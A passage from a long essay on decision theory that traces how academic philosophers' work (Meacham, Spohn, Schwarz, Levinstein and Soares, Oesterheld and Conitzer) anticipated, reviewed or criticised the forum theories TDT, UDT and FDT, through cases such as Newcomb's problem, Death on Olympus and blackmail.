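Meacham also discusses an academic counterpart of Yudkowsky's argument about machines that rewrite themselves. In 1982 Brian Skyrms had treated the choice of a decision theory as a decision problem and asked when a theory would recommend itself. Meacham points out that EDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and CDT fails it in the Satan's apple problem. When someone on LessWrong proposed the term "self-endorsement" for an agent that would choose to keep its own decision theory, Kollin replied that this sounded like what philosophers call "self-recommendation".

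Cohesive decision theory raises some of the questions that troubled UDT's supporters. One is which initial beliefs the agent should use. Her actual first beliefs seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence. People also asked him why anyone should do what seems reasonable by her initial beliefs instead of her current ones. He fairly answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, but his answer gives an opponent no reason to accept his theory.

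Cohesive theory also has a problem with weakness of will, which is less serious for a machine than for a person. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so according to cohesive theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. Dai could leave weakness of will out of his theory because his agent is a program whose output determines what it does.

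Meacham's agents are ordinary people with beliefs, and his formula contains nothing about computations or logical consequences. The evidential version can cooperate with a twin because the twins' strategies are correlated. But unlike TDT, it cannot distinguish that correlation from one produced by a gene. He also sketches a global version, in which every possible agent follows her part of a single strategy for all of them. That goes beyond UDT, which coordinates only agents whose outputs are connected.

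Meacham and Dai probably did not take the idea from each other. Meacham's draft is dated 20 May 2009, and Dai posted UDT that August. Meacham used his theory mainly as a counterexample to the claim that no rule can save agents who can't bind themselves, and put most of the discussion in a long footnote. This may be why philosophers have, as far as Kollin knows, seldom discussed the theory.

### A decision as a common cause

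In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Wolfgang Spohn anticipated a different part of the forum theories. Spohn teaches at Konstanz, where Marion Ledwig wrote the thesis that Yudkowsky recommended to his readers. He had been "an ardent two-boxer" since 1976, but had come to find the usual two-boxer reply, that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality, self-pitying and wrong. He first presented his new argument in April 2003.

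Causal theorists usually draw a graph with a node for the agent's act. Spohn adds a separate node for the decision behind the act, which includes the agent's beliefs, desires and intention. He explains why with the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin will make you ill for a few hours. She will check your intention with a brain scanner, and you get the money whether or not you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, so it seems you can't intend to.

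Spohn replies that a person who has really decided also refuses to reconsider. Your decision before midnight then causes both the scanner's reading and your drinking. The money outweighs the illness, so CDT recommends deciding to drink.

Spohn treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. If your decision causes both the prediction and your taking one box, deciding to take one box has the better effects. A simpler graph that leaves the decision out needs an arrow from your act back to the earlier prediction. He calls this arrow a "shadow arrow", because it records only that the act and the prediction have a common cause.

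He doesn't recommend acting on every correlation. In the smoking lesion problem, he says you should smoke. But if the desire to smoke caused cancer by some route other than smoking, he says you should not smoke, and that if you were rational you would not even want to.

People usually start thinking about Newcomb's problem once the boxes are in front of them, which is too late to influence the predictor. Spohn responds to this objection by suggesting that you may have been committed to taking one box all along without having thought about it, just as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked. He admits that this may be the weak part of his account of the problem.

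In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reads Spohn as advising people to bind themselves to one-boxing before they know they will face the problem. Schwarz doubts that this would leave them better off, and invents "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the new game, but committed one-boxers leave with $1,000 and two-boxers with $1,001,000. Schwarz argues that you can't say which disposition is better without knowing how common each kind of demon is. This is a good objection to advice about which disposition to acquire, but it doesn't address Spohn's claim that one-boxing is right when your decision did cause the prediction.

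Spohn's graph looks very much like TDT's, but his extra node stands for an event in one person's mind, so it can affect only what happens later. TDT's node stands for the result of a calculation, which has no date. If a predictor worked out before you were born what you would do, Spohn can't draw an arrow from your decision to the prediction, while Yudkowsky can connect both to the calculation. The same is true of your decision and that of a twin who has never had contact with you.

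### What CDT, EDT and FDT came to mean

On the forums and in MIRI's papers, "CDT" (causal decision theory) usually meant Judea Pearl's version, which evaluates an act by cutting its links to its causes in a causal graph ("graph surgery"). Yudkowsky and Soares argued that CDT therefore requires agents in Newcomb's problem to imagine an impossible situation in which their decision function returns "two boxes" while their body takes one.

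Schwarz replied that causal theorists don't claim this. On his account, when you consider what would happen if you took one box, you imagine a situation in which you also decided to take one box. He wrote that Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms certainly don't appeal to impossible suppositions here, and that even Pearl probably doesn't. If he is right, the criticism applies at most to one way of reading the graphs, and FDT's need for counterpossibles is a disadvantage that CDT doesn't share.

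The boundaries between decision theories were not clear inside philosophy either. Spohn noted that there was no agreed version of CDT and insisted that two-boxing can't define it. In 1982 Ellery Eells had defended a version of EDT that takes both boxes. He assumed that some hidden cause influences both the prediction and your intention. Once you know your own intention, he argued, your act gives you no further evidence about the prediction, so you may as well take the extra thousand.

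Philosophers call this kind of argument the "tickle defence", and evidential theorists use it to answer the smoking lesion. Forum writers often treated the lesion case as a refutation of EDT, but EDT's defenders never accepted this. Schwarz, who prefers CDT, credits Arif Ahmed and Huw Price with arguing convincingly that a case of the required kind would have to be highly unusual. Price (2011) also uses Newcomb problems to argue for a modest subjectivism about causation. If he is right, the causal facts are not a fully independent standard for judging EDT.

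If the tickle defence works, EDT agrees with CDT, as Simon Huttegger explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. An evidential theorist who uses the defence to permit smoking therefore needs a reason why it doesn't also lead to two-boxing. Huttegger thinks the defence does work given an adequate account of how rational people deliberate, although Skyrms had argued that Eells's account doesn't reliably make it work. Forum writers were right that it is hard to get both smoking and one-boxing from EDT, but any who thought philosophers had agreed that EDT fails were mistaken.

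Schwarz also disputed the FDT paper's repeated claim that, under EDT, an agent who is certain of performing some act must perform it. He guessed that the claim was based on the alternative having a probability of zero, which would leave probabilities conditional on it undefined. Many people who work on probability deny that such conditional probabilities must be undefined, and he saw no reason why an option without a defined value should count as worse.

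"FDT" has a narrow and a broad meaning. The 2017 paper presents one theory with one formula, but according to Abram Demski of MIRI, its authors meant the name as an umbrella term for theories in the style of UDT. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) focuses on the paper to keep the subject of discussion clear. Someone who uses the name broadly can accept a criticism of that formula and still call themselves a supporter of FDT.

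### What would happen if you took one box?

Fusco (2023) writes the expected utilities of EDT and CDT as the same sum, but with different ways of supposing that you choose an act. Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper think the right way is to ask what would happen if you chose it. Much of the FDT paper seems to do the same. It recommends taking one box because you would get a million if you took only one.

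Schwarz pointed out that on this reading FDT is a special case of CDT. Supporters of the two theories would agree on the formula and disagree only about which statements of the form "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" are true. "Causal" would then be a poor name for the broader theory, because the truth of those statements wouldn't have to depend on cause and effect. The philosopher John Collins had already made much the same complaint about the name.

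But the FDT paper would then need to defend some surprising claims about English. Suppose the boxes are transparent, the large one is empty, and the predictor has been wrong before. It is natural to say that if you took only the large box, you would get an empty box. Terry Horgan had noticed that people can also hear such a sentence in a "backtracking" way: if you were to take only the large box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the box would be full. Schwarz accepts that this reading is available when the predictor is very reliable, but he finds the ordinary one much more natural when it isn't.

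Blackmail shows that FDT can't be a kind of CDT. An FDT agent refuses to pay because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. When it calculates the value of refusing, it has to consider mostly situations in which nobody threatens it, so it has nothing to refuse. If it were supposing the act of refusing, as CDT does, it would refuse in every situation it considered. It must instead be supposing that FDT's output for this problem is "refuse".

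Schwarz recommended stating the theory throughout in terms of what would happen if FDT had a certain output, and dropping the claims about what would happen if you performed the act. The formula in the paper already has this form, so mostly the explanations around it would have needed to change. But the theory would have lost some of its appeal. "You would get a million if you took one box" sounds like an ordinary reason to take one box, whereas it takes a further argument to get such a reason from "you would get a million if FDT's output were 'one box'".

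### The dispute of 2012

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), published *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, which lists academic precedents for the Sequences, the long series of posts in which Yudkowsky set out his views. Muehlhauser wanted to correct readers who thought that the views common on LessWrong were more parochial, or Yudkowsky's posts more original, than they were. He also wanted to help people find related research.

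Most of his list concerned other subjects, such as evolution and cognitive bias. On decision theory, he noted that Yudkowsky's 2008 post on Newcomb's problem repeats a common debate among philosophers. He also wrote that Spohn had "previously discovered" TDT as a variant of CDT, though he didn't think Yudkowsky had known of this work. He explained that both men used Pearl's graphs, added nodes for the agent's decision process, intervened on those nodes, and chose the value with the highest expected utility. He added that they differed in major ways in their motivations and in how they developed their theories.

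Yudkowsky objected in the comments that finding a vaguely similar conclusion in the literature doesn't mean someone had already done the work. For example, other people had thought you should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma without being able to formalize why. He also corrected the description of TDT, saying it doesn't artificially cut the decision off from its causes. If you know which algorithm you are running but not its output, you should learn nothing more about that output from facts about what led you to run it. Muehlhauser edited his post to allow for this.

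They also disagreed about how people would read the list. After one long-time LessWrong reader tweeted that the Sequences were mostly not original, Yudkowsky said this was a predictable result of the post. Muehlhauser replied that he had qualified his claims, and added a line saying that most of the content was probably original. He also said that people had discussed TDT for years before he and another reader independently came across Spohn's work that summer. Another commenter noted that the institute's potential donors might treat the originality of the Sequences as evidence of Yudkowsky's ability.

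Muehlhauser was right that the forum had overlooked important work, and that Spohn had already added a decision node to the graph and used it to defend one-boxing. But "previously discovered" overstates how closely Spohn's work resembles TDT. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post observed that Spohn had tried and failed to justify cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma convincingly. The commenter thought Spohn lacked the ideas of a decision as an algorithm and of a logical correlation between two instances of it, both of which are central to TDT.

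They are also the best candidates for what was new in the forum theories. By 1990 philosophers had already defended the main recommendations, which were one-boxing, cooperating with a twin and keeping promises to one's own disadvantage. The forum also proposed judging a whole policy by one's starting beliefs, but Meacham wrote down nearly the same rule at about the same time. The academic theories did not explain how an agent that is uncertain about the output of its own program should reason about everything that depends on that output.

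The combination was new as well. Kollin suggests that a version of Meacham's theory built on Spohn's CDT would be basically the same as the causal forms of UDT or FDT. Dai has replied that no academic seems to have put the pieces together before the forum did. He accepts that Meacham's theory is equivalent to an updateless EDT or CDT, but says it lacks the idea of the agent as an algorithm. That idea is the most original part of the forum's theories but also the least complete, because nobody on the forum has worked out how to reason about an algorithm returning something other than its actual output.

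## How did academic philosophers receive the forum theories?

In 2010 the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) published Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory (TDT), which was over a hundred pages long. A professional philosopher who sometimes commented on LessWrong sent it to five of the world's leading decision theorists, hoping they would take the theory seriously. According to this philosopher, those who replied had clearly not grasped the main idea. Because they were so able, the philosopher blamed the paper for not being clear enough.

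One person's account of a few private replies is weak evidence, but people close to the Institute also thought presentation was a problem. The LessWrong post *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals* (SIAI was the Institute's old abbreviation) advised the Institute to write in the style of English-language philosophy. The post said that guides for undergraduates would not be enough, and that the only way to learn the style was to read hundreds of journal articles.

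### A $20,000 grant

In February 2012 the Institute gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs a $20,000 grant to write a paper on TDT, according to the *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, February 2012* (2012). Briggs was well qualified. *The Philosopher's Annual*, which selects the ten best philosophy papers of each year, had already chosen two by Briggs, including one about paradoxes in decision theory.

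On LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, gave the grant as an example of the research that donations could buy. In the discussion, one person explained that Briggs would have to condense about 200 pages of material into a journal article of 20 or 30 pages, which would take many months. Some readers would have preferred a prize open to anyone. Another thought that a single paper by Briggs would get more attention than dozens by other people. When someone asked what would happen if Briggs decided that TDT didn't work, the reply was that this might be the best use of the money, because it would save the Institute from pursuing a dead end.

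Briggs does not seem to have published a paper on TDT. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* announced that Alex Altair, a newly hired research fellow, was working on one. Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* still lists "the time they tried to hire a philosophy prof to write up TDT?" among the episodes it needs to cover. The grant therefore shows that the Institute wanted academic scrutiny and was willing to pay for it, but not what Briggs thought of the theory.

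### Meeting in Cambridge

MIRI's researchers met a large group of academic decision theorists in May 2015, at a week-long conference in Cambridge called "Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". The philosophers Arif Ahmed and Huw Price were the main organisers, with help from MIRI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the university. MIRI also provided most of the funding, judging by the announcement *Self-Prediction in Decision Theory and AI*, which says that two philosophical charities paid for graduate bursaries.

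CSER's *Self-prediction in Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence (Workshop)* describes its subject as agents whose confidence about what they will decide affects their deliberation. This subject suited both philosophers and MIRI. Philosophers had been arguing about cases such as Death in Damascus, where leaning towards one option makes the other look better, and MIRI was studying programs that can prove things about their own output.

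MIRI (2014) lists twenty speakers, only three of them from MIRI. One was James Joyce, whose story of Rachel and Irene Yudkowsky had criticised on Overcoming Bias seven years earlier. The others included the philosophers Alan Hájek, Kenny Easwaran and Preston Greene, the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Stuart Russell, and Vladimir Slepnev, who had posted some of the forum's decision problems and by then worked at Google.

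MIRI (2015) counted at least six of the talks as dealing with problems from its research agenda. Nate Soares spoke about theories of counterfactuals in "What is a what if?". His colleague Patrick LaVictoire spoke about agents that decide by proving theorems about each other, and Benja Fallenstein spoke about how an agent can reason about a successor more intelligent than itself.

The following year, Soares wrote in an online discussion that MIRI's approach had drawn a lot of interest from professional decision theorists at the Cambridge conference, and he promised more news within months. A critic of MIRI replied that it had widely hyped TDT and updateless decision theory (UDT), but that both had then remained obscure.

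A longer series of conferences, "Decision Theory and the Future of AI", began in Cambridge in 2017 and continued in Munich and Canberra. *Editorial to "Decision theory and the future of AI"* (Liu, Hartmann and Price, 2021) introduces a special issue of the journal *Synthese* that grew out of the series. It names two research centres in Cambridge and one in Munich as the founders, and does not mention MIRI. PhilEvents' *Decision & AI 2017* lists ten speakers for the first meeting, including Briggs, and lists none of them as affiliated with MIRI.

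The editorial also describes a much broader subject than the one discussed on the forums. Its examples include software that selects people's news or recommends prison sentences, and it covers the question of how people can understand machines' decisions. Philosophers had accepted that AI raises questions for decision theory, but that doesn't mean they had accepted TDT or UDT.

### Death on Olympus

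Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that functional decision theory (FDT) handles cases in which evidential decision theory (EDT) or causal decision theory (CDT) goes wrong. Ben Levinstein is an academic philosopher, and the paper appeared in a leading philosophy journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*, in May 2020. MIRI had announced it more than three years earlier, in March 2017. In a manuscript version, they wrote that EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", but the published abstract has only "counterexamples".

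Levinstein and Soares accepted that intuitions about Newcomb's problem are too divided to settle anything, so they looked for other cases with less controversial answers. They argued against EDT using XOR blackmail, the case of the letter about termites. Their argument against CDT began with Death in Damascus, where Death has predicted whether you will stay or flee.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes how, on Joyce's account, a causal decision theorist comes to find staying and fleeing equally good. Suppose that life is worth $1,000 to you, fleeing costs $1, and you start out 90% confident that you will stay. Staying is then worth $100 and fleeing $899, so you become more confident that you will flee. But that makes fleeing look worse, and you keep adjusting your confidence until the two options are worth the same.

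Causal theorists disagree about what CDT says to do next. Joyce says you may do either. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells you only what to believe at this point, not what to do. Levinstein and Soares admit that some version of CDT might also give a better answer when someone offers to sell you a coin that Death can't predict. They therefore wanted a case on which all the usual versions agree.

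In their main new case, Death on Olympus, Death is again a perfect predictor and has told you he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If Death goes somewhere else, you live forever, which is worth $1,000 to you. If you die on Olympus, you get to talk with the gods, which is worth $1,501. After the cost of the climb, dying on Olympus is worth $500 and surviving there is worth −$1.

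| | Death is in Aleppo | Death is in Damascus | Death is on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| You go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| You stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| You climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

The agent's choice has no causal effect on where Death goes, and climbing Olympus is the worst option wherever Death goes, so CDT rules it out. A causal decision theorist goes to one of the cities, meets Death there and gets nothing. An FDT agent reasons that Death's prediction depends on the output of her decision function, so Death will be wherever she goes. She climbs Olympus and gets $500. Levinstein and Soares know of only one causal theory that doesn't rule out climbing Olympus, Wolfgang Spohn's, which also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

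The case is less independent of Newcomb's problem than they suggest. If we remove Damascus, going to Aleppo is still better than climbing Olympus wherever Death is, yet people who climb still end up richer. Similarly, two-boxing is better whatever was predicted, yet one-boxers end up richer. A two-boxer who accepts being predictably poorer can say that the climber gets $500 but could have had $1,000 by going to either city. Including Damascus does make CDT look worse, because a causal decision theorist who has chosen one city will wish she had chosen the other, a regret the two-boxer doesn't have. But that regret doesn't give her a new reason to climb.

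EDT also recommends climbing, but Levinstein and Soares think it does so for the wrong reason, because it would treat any other correlation the same way. Their case for preferring FDT to EDT therefore depends on whether readers agree that paying in XOR blackmail is a mistake.

### A case that gave FDT trouble

Levinstein and Soares also discuss an apparent counterexample to FDT, Joyce's "Murder Lesion". You are deciding whether to shoot a tyrant, and you care only about how well life in your country will go. Twenty percent of people have a brain lesion that steadies their nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with it, 80% shoot, and they always miss, which makes the tyrant worse. Of those without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0.

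CDT also has trouble here. A causal decision theorist who uses Joyce's method stops deliberating when she is 25% confident that she has the lesion, because shooting and not shooting are then both worth 0. If almost everyone who shoots has the lesion and almost nobody else does, she ends up shooting about a quarter of the time and averages about −7.5, while someone who never shoots gets 0.

Levinstein and Soares argue that the lesion can't cause an FDT agent's decision, because FDT is a fixed mathematical function and a lesion can't change what a function returns. They are responding to the suggestion that FDT should treat the lesion as a cause of the decision and so give the same answer as CDT. On their view, the lesion must affect behaviour in some other way. In the version they work out, it influences which of two built-in programs a person has. One program sometimes makes the person shoot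 automatically, and the other sometimes makes them refrain. The rest of the time, both programs follow FDT.

FDT's recommendation matters only when neither program acts automatically. The example's numbers keep the chance of having the lesion at 20% in those situations. Shooting is then worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, compared with 0 for not shooting, so FDT recommends shooting.

In the population that Joyce described, though, two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so those who shoot average about −17, while those who don't get 0. Levinstein and Soares grant that people who shoot may do worse on average, but attribute this to factors that an FDT agent can't control. Causal theorists give the same explanation for the empty box in Newcomb's problem. Levinstein and Soares can consistently accept it only for the lesion, because they hold that the prediction depends on the agent's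 decision function and the lesion does not. But a causal theorist who rejects that view has no reason to accept the explanation for the lesion and reject it for the empty box.

The answer to "Psychopath Button", a problem from the philosopher Andy Egan, also depends on how one draws the graph. You would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are confident that only a psychopath would press it. Levinstein and Soares assume that being a psychopath consists partly in how you would act. Your decision function then affects whether you are one, and FDT tells you not to press. They mention in a footnote that psychopathy might instead influence your behaviour without passing through your reasoning, as the lesion does. FDT could then recommend pressing if psychopaths are rare enough.

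The manuscript leaves out most of the recommendations that philosophers find hardest to accept. It does not discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, transparent boxes, mechanical blackmail or counterfactual mugging, cases where FDT requires the agent to accept a loss she can see. The authors say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT with "a few more important differences" from CDT, which they leave for elsewhere. They therefore defend the idea that an agent chooses for everything that depends on her decision function, but say almost nothing in defence of ignoring what she has observed.

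### Why a journal rejected the other paper

Yudkowsky and Soares had submitted a long presentation of FDT to a philosophy journal, which rejected it after a round of revision. Wolfgang Schwarz, one of the referees, doesn't usually publish his reports. He made an exception in *On Functional Decision Theory* because Yudkowsky and Soares were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining acceptance within it.

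Schwarz had recommended that the journal allow a resubmission with major revisions. The editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one revision, a decision he found understandable. He stressed that he did not object to publication merely because he disagreed with the paper, since he is rarely convinced by the papers he reads. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, be placed correctly in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments. In his view, this one met only the first standard.

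He found the paper unclear mainly because it switched between supposing that the agent performs an act and supposing that FDT has a certain output. He also objected that it omitted Gauthier, Fisher, and nearly all the detailed versions of CDT.

The most technical part of his report concerns a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions behaves as if maximising expected utility. Joyce had proved one for CDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that it could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz doubted this for two reasons:

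- Joyce's theorem assumes that when you suppose you do something, you are certain within that supposition that you do it. In blackmail cases, supposing that FDT's output is "refuse" makes it likely that you have nothing to refuse.
- The theorem also assumes that your probabilities remain coherent. An FDT agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood while still believing basic arithmetic, and arithmetic may imply that the supposition is false. If so, she gives probability 1 to some statements and not to everything that follows from them.

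He also asked how much else changes in such a supposition. When an agent imagines FDT giving a different output for blackmail cases, does the output for an unrelated problem stay the same? If it doesn't, FDT may recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of a different act in another. The paper had no rule to prevent this.

Schwarz also objected to the claim that FDT "outperforms" its rivals in fair problems. Causal theorists would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair in the paper's sense, because the outcome depends on what is already in the box as well as on the agent's behaviour. Evidential theorists would interpret "depends" in terms of evidence, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. He concluded that there was no neutral standard by which FDT always wins.

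He still thought that the paper "could probably have been published after a few rounds of major revisions". He noted that leading philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he denied that this one had failed because its authors were outsiders. A referee may not be the best judge of whether that mattered, but his specific complaints are easy to check against the paper, and most would apply whoever had written it.

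Levinstein and Soares avoid several of these problems in their paper. They cite Gauthier, Spohn and Christopher Meacham as having had related ideas, engage with Joyce's and Arntzenius's versions of CDT, and limit themselves to a few cases. But they admit early on that they have no theory of counterpossibles either, and say that FDT can't succeed without such a theory or a way to avoid needing one. So that gap alone did not make FDT unpublishable. The two papers probably had different referees, and we can't tell how much Levinstein's experience of academic writing helped their paper get accepted.

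Much of the later debate took place outside the journals. Schwarz published his report on his blog, and in 2019 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had read a revised draft of the Damascus paper, posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* on LessWrong. Forum readers could easily find and answer these objections, but an academic who followed only the journals would have seen the case for FDT without its best-known criticisms.

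### Taking money from causal decision theorists

*The Philosophical Quarterly* also published an argument against CDT that does not depend on FDT. Caspar Oesterheld, who posts on LessWrong, wrote it with his PhD adviser, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021) describes an offer that people who follow CDT would accept even though they can expect to lose money by it.

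A seller shows you two closed boxes and lets you buy one for $1, or neither. The seller has already predicted your choice and put $3 in each box they expected you not to buy. The seller's predictions are right 75% of the time.

Your choice has no causal effect on what is in the boxes. Let p₁ be your probability that the seller expected you to buy box 1, and p₂ your probability that the seller expected you to buy box 2. By CDT, the value of each purchase is:

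- Box 1: $3 × (1 − p₁) − $1
- Box 2: $3 × (1 − p₂) − $1

The seller can't have expected you to buy both, so p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is no more than 1/2. The corresponding box contains at least $1.50 on average and costs $1. Under CDT, you should therefore buy a box, expecting a profit of at least $0.50.

But 75% of the time, the seller has predicted which box you buy and left it empty, so your average result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent makes this second calculation and keeps the dollar. An FDT agent does too, if the seller's prediction depends on the agent's decision function. The seller profits from causal decision theorists whenever the predictions are right more than two-thirds of the time.

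Joyce's method of deliberation doesn't help. As you become more inclined to buy box 1, box 2 looks more attractive, and eventually you are equally confident of buying either. Each box then seems to contain $1.50 on average, so buying still looks better than walking away. Choosing between the boxes with a coin that the seller can't predict would help, because your average profit would then really be at least $0.50. The argument works only if you can't do this.

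A causal theorist can reply that at least one box always contains $3, so a buyer who loses money has bought the wrong one. This is similar to Lewis's answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", but it is less convincing here. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer never leaves with less money than she brought. Here the buyer could keep her dollar by doing nothing, yet she buys a box knowing that buyers lose money on average.

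Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the case to create a sure loss. Schwarz gives the numbers in *More troublesome sequential choices*. Before seeing the two boxes, the agent can pay $0.20 to avoid the offer. If she doesn't pay, she chooses as before. A causal decision theorist who knows how she will reason later expects that she would then buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so under CDT she should pay the $0.20. She loses that amount for certain, when she could have kept all her money by neither paying nor buying. Philosophers call a series of choices that guarantees a loss a diachronic Dutch book.

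According to Schwarz, who defends CDT, Oesterheld and Conitzer take "orthodox CDT" to recommend buying at the second stage. A defender of CDT could develop a version that doesn't give this advice, or could accept the advice and blame the sure loss on the agent's inability to commit herself in advance. If she could commit herself to buying nothing, CDT would tell her to do so, and she would save the $0.20. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had said much the same about Eve, who eats Satan's whole apple because she can't commit herself to stopping.

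This second defence seems reasonable for the two-stage version, but it doesn't address the original offer, where the buyer makes only one choice. The original offer is therefore the more serious problem for CDT. EDT is also open to exploitation, since Arntzenius's baseball bettor loses money by following it when a predictor tells her before each bet whether she will win.

The argument also shows that ideas were moving between the forums and the universities. Oesterheld acknowledged on LessWrong that Stuart Armstrong had posted an almost identical scenario there and that Abram Demski had written about a similar Dutch book. He also pointed to related arguments by the philosophers Jack Spencer and Arif Ahmed. In his post, Schwarz discusses another 2021 paper, by J. Dmitri Gallow, that raises a problem for CDT in sequences of choices. Philosophers could join this discussion without first deciding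 whether a person is an algorithm.

### Sympathy without conversion

Some academic philosophers also shared the forums' view that a decision theory should make its followers successful. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, a chapter in Ahmed's edited volume on Newcomb's problem, Greene (2018) notes that followers of EDT get richer than followers of CDT in the standard problem. He argues that this doesn't vindicate EDT, because its success doesn't generalise. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT take both and usually find the large one empty. Greene then considers theories whose followers get rich in both versions.

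Greene had spoken at the 2015 conference, and his chapter mentions FDT as an improved form of Meacham's cohesive decision theory. The chapter is probably the closest the academic literature came to Yudkowsky's slogan that rational agents should win. But judging theories by success does not commit anyone to FDT in particular. The evidential version of Meacham's theory also recommends leaving the thousand dollars in the transparent box, and it needs no account of what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output.

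David Chalmers, one of the philosophers behind the PhilPapers surveys, has also expressed interest in TDT and UDT. Asked about LessWrong on Reddit, he wrote that communities with their own distinctive assumptions are an important way for philosophy to make progress. This is a reason to value the forum whether or not its theories are right.

Few academics, if any, have gone further. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021) still described CDT as the dominant theory among working decision theorists. In June 2026 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who leans towards CDT, claimed in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. The post originally allowed for one exception, because the blogger believed that Levinstein accepted it, but the blogger later added a correction that he doesn't and that the number is "literally zero".

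Bentham's Bulldog does not cite a survey, and one unknown supporter would make the claim false. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 21% of the 48 decision theorists who answered chose one box in Newcomb's problem, which is about ten people. FDT recommends one-boxing in the usual version of the problem, so any FDT supporters in the sample should be among those ten. That group should also include the followers of EDT, which has well-known academic defenders such as Ahmed. The number of FDT supporters in 2020 was therefore probably very small, even if it was not zero.

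Publications are a poor way to count supporters of FDT. Levinstein co-wrote the only presentation of the theory in the *Journal of Philosophy*, but apparently does not accept it. Philosophers often develop a position because they find it interesting or think it deserves a better defence.

A LessWrong reader objected to counting only academics, arguing that many people who work on decision theory are at AI companies or research organisations outside the universities, and that a good number of them accept some form of FDT. This is compatible with the blogger's claim. FDT has supporters among people who work on decision theory professionally, but hardly any of them seem to be in philosophy departments.

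## How strong are the philosophers' objections to functional decision theory?

Critics of functional decision theory (FDT) most often object that people who follow it would accept terrible losses they could easily avoid. They also argue that the theory is too incomplete to yield definite advice, and they dispute the claim that it "outperforms" its rivals. Forum writers have answered some of these criticisms well but have barely addressed others.

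### Ruin or one dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. You can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. You know you will never face this situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing, because such blackmailers mostly leave refusers alone. Schwarz can't see how that matters to someone who has already received the threat.

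FDT does not recommend refusing every blackmailer. In the mechanical blackmail case from Yudkowsky and Soares, where refusing to pay $1,000 costs $1 million, it recommends paying if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens more than 0.1% of the people who would refuse. By the same reasoning, if ruin costs you $1 million, you should refuse the $1 demand in Schwarz's example only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. No real blackmailer is that accurate, so FDT would recommend that a real victim pay. But Schwarz is entitled to imagine a blackmailer who predicts that well, and in that case FDT recommends refusing while Schwarz thinks the victim should pay.

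Schwarz writes that neither side can prove its judgement about this case right "from neutral premises", and he does not claim that the case refutes FDT. A LessWrong user called dxu replied that the person facing the threat might exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that the decision whether to pay settles whether that person is real. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

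His other case, Procreation, is stranger but harder to answer. You are deciding whether to have a child, and you know that having one would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, and you would much prefer a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends having the child.

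Suppose, for example, that a childless life is worth 10 to you, a miserable life with a child is worth 6, and never existing is worth 0. If FDT had advised your father against having a child, there was still a one-in-ten chance that he would have had you. If FDT's output is "have a child", you exist and get 6. If its output is "don't", you have a one-in-ten chance of existing and getting 10, which averages 1. FDT therefore recommends having the child, which gives you 6, although you already exist and could have had 10 by remaining childless.

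One reader of Schwarz's post argued that the story is impossible if every generation follows FDT without error, because some ancestor must have been the first to face the choice and would have had no reason to have a child. Schwarz replied that he had not meant a version without errors. He also saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here, since they do better only if the average includes people who never come into existence.

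The Procreation case also undercuts a common defence of refusing blackmail, that you are better off being the kind of person who refuses. An engineer designing you to have a good life would not make you have the child, because your design has no effect on your father. FDT recommends having the child only because it treats your father's decision as an output of the same function as yours.

### Bomb

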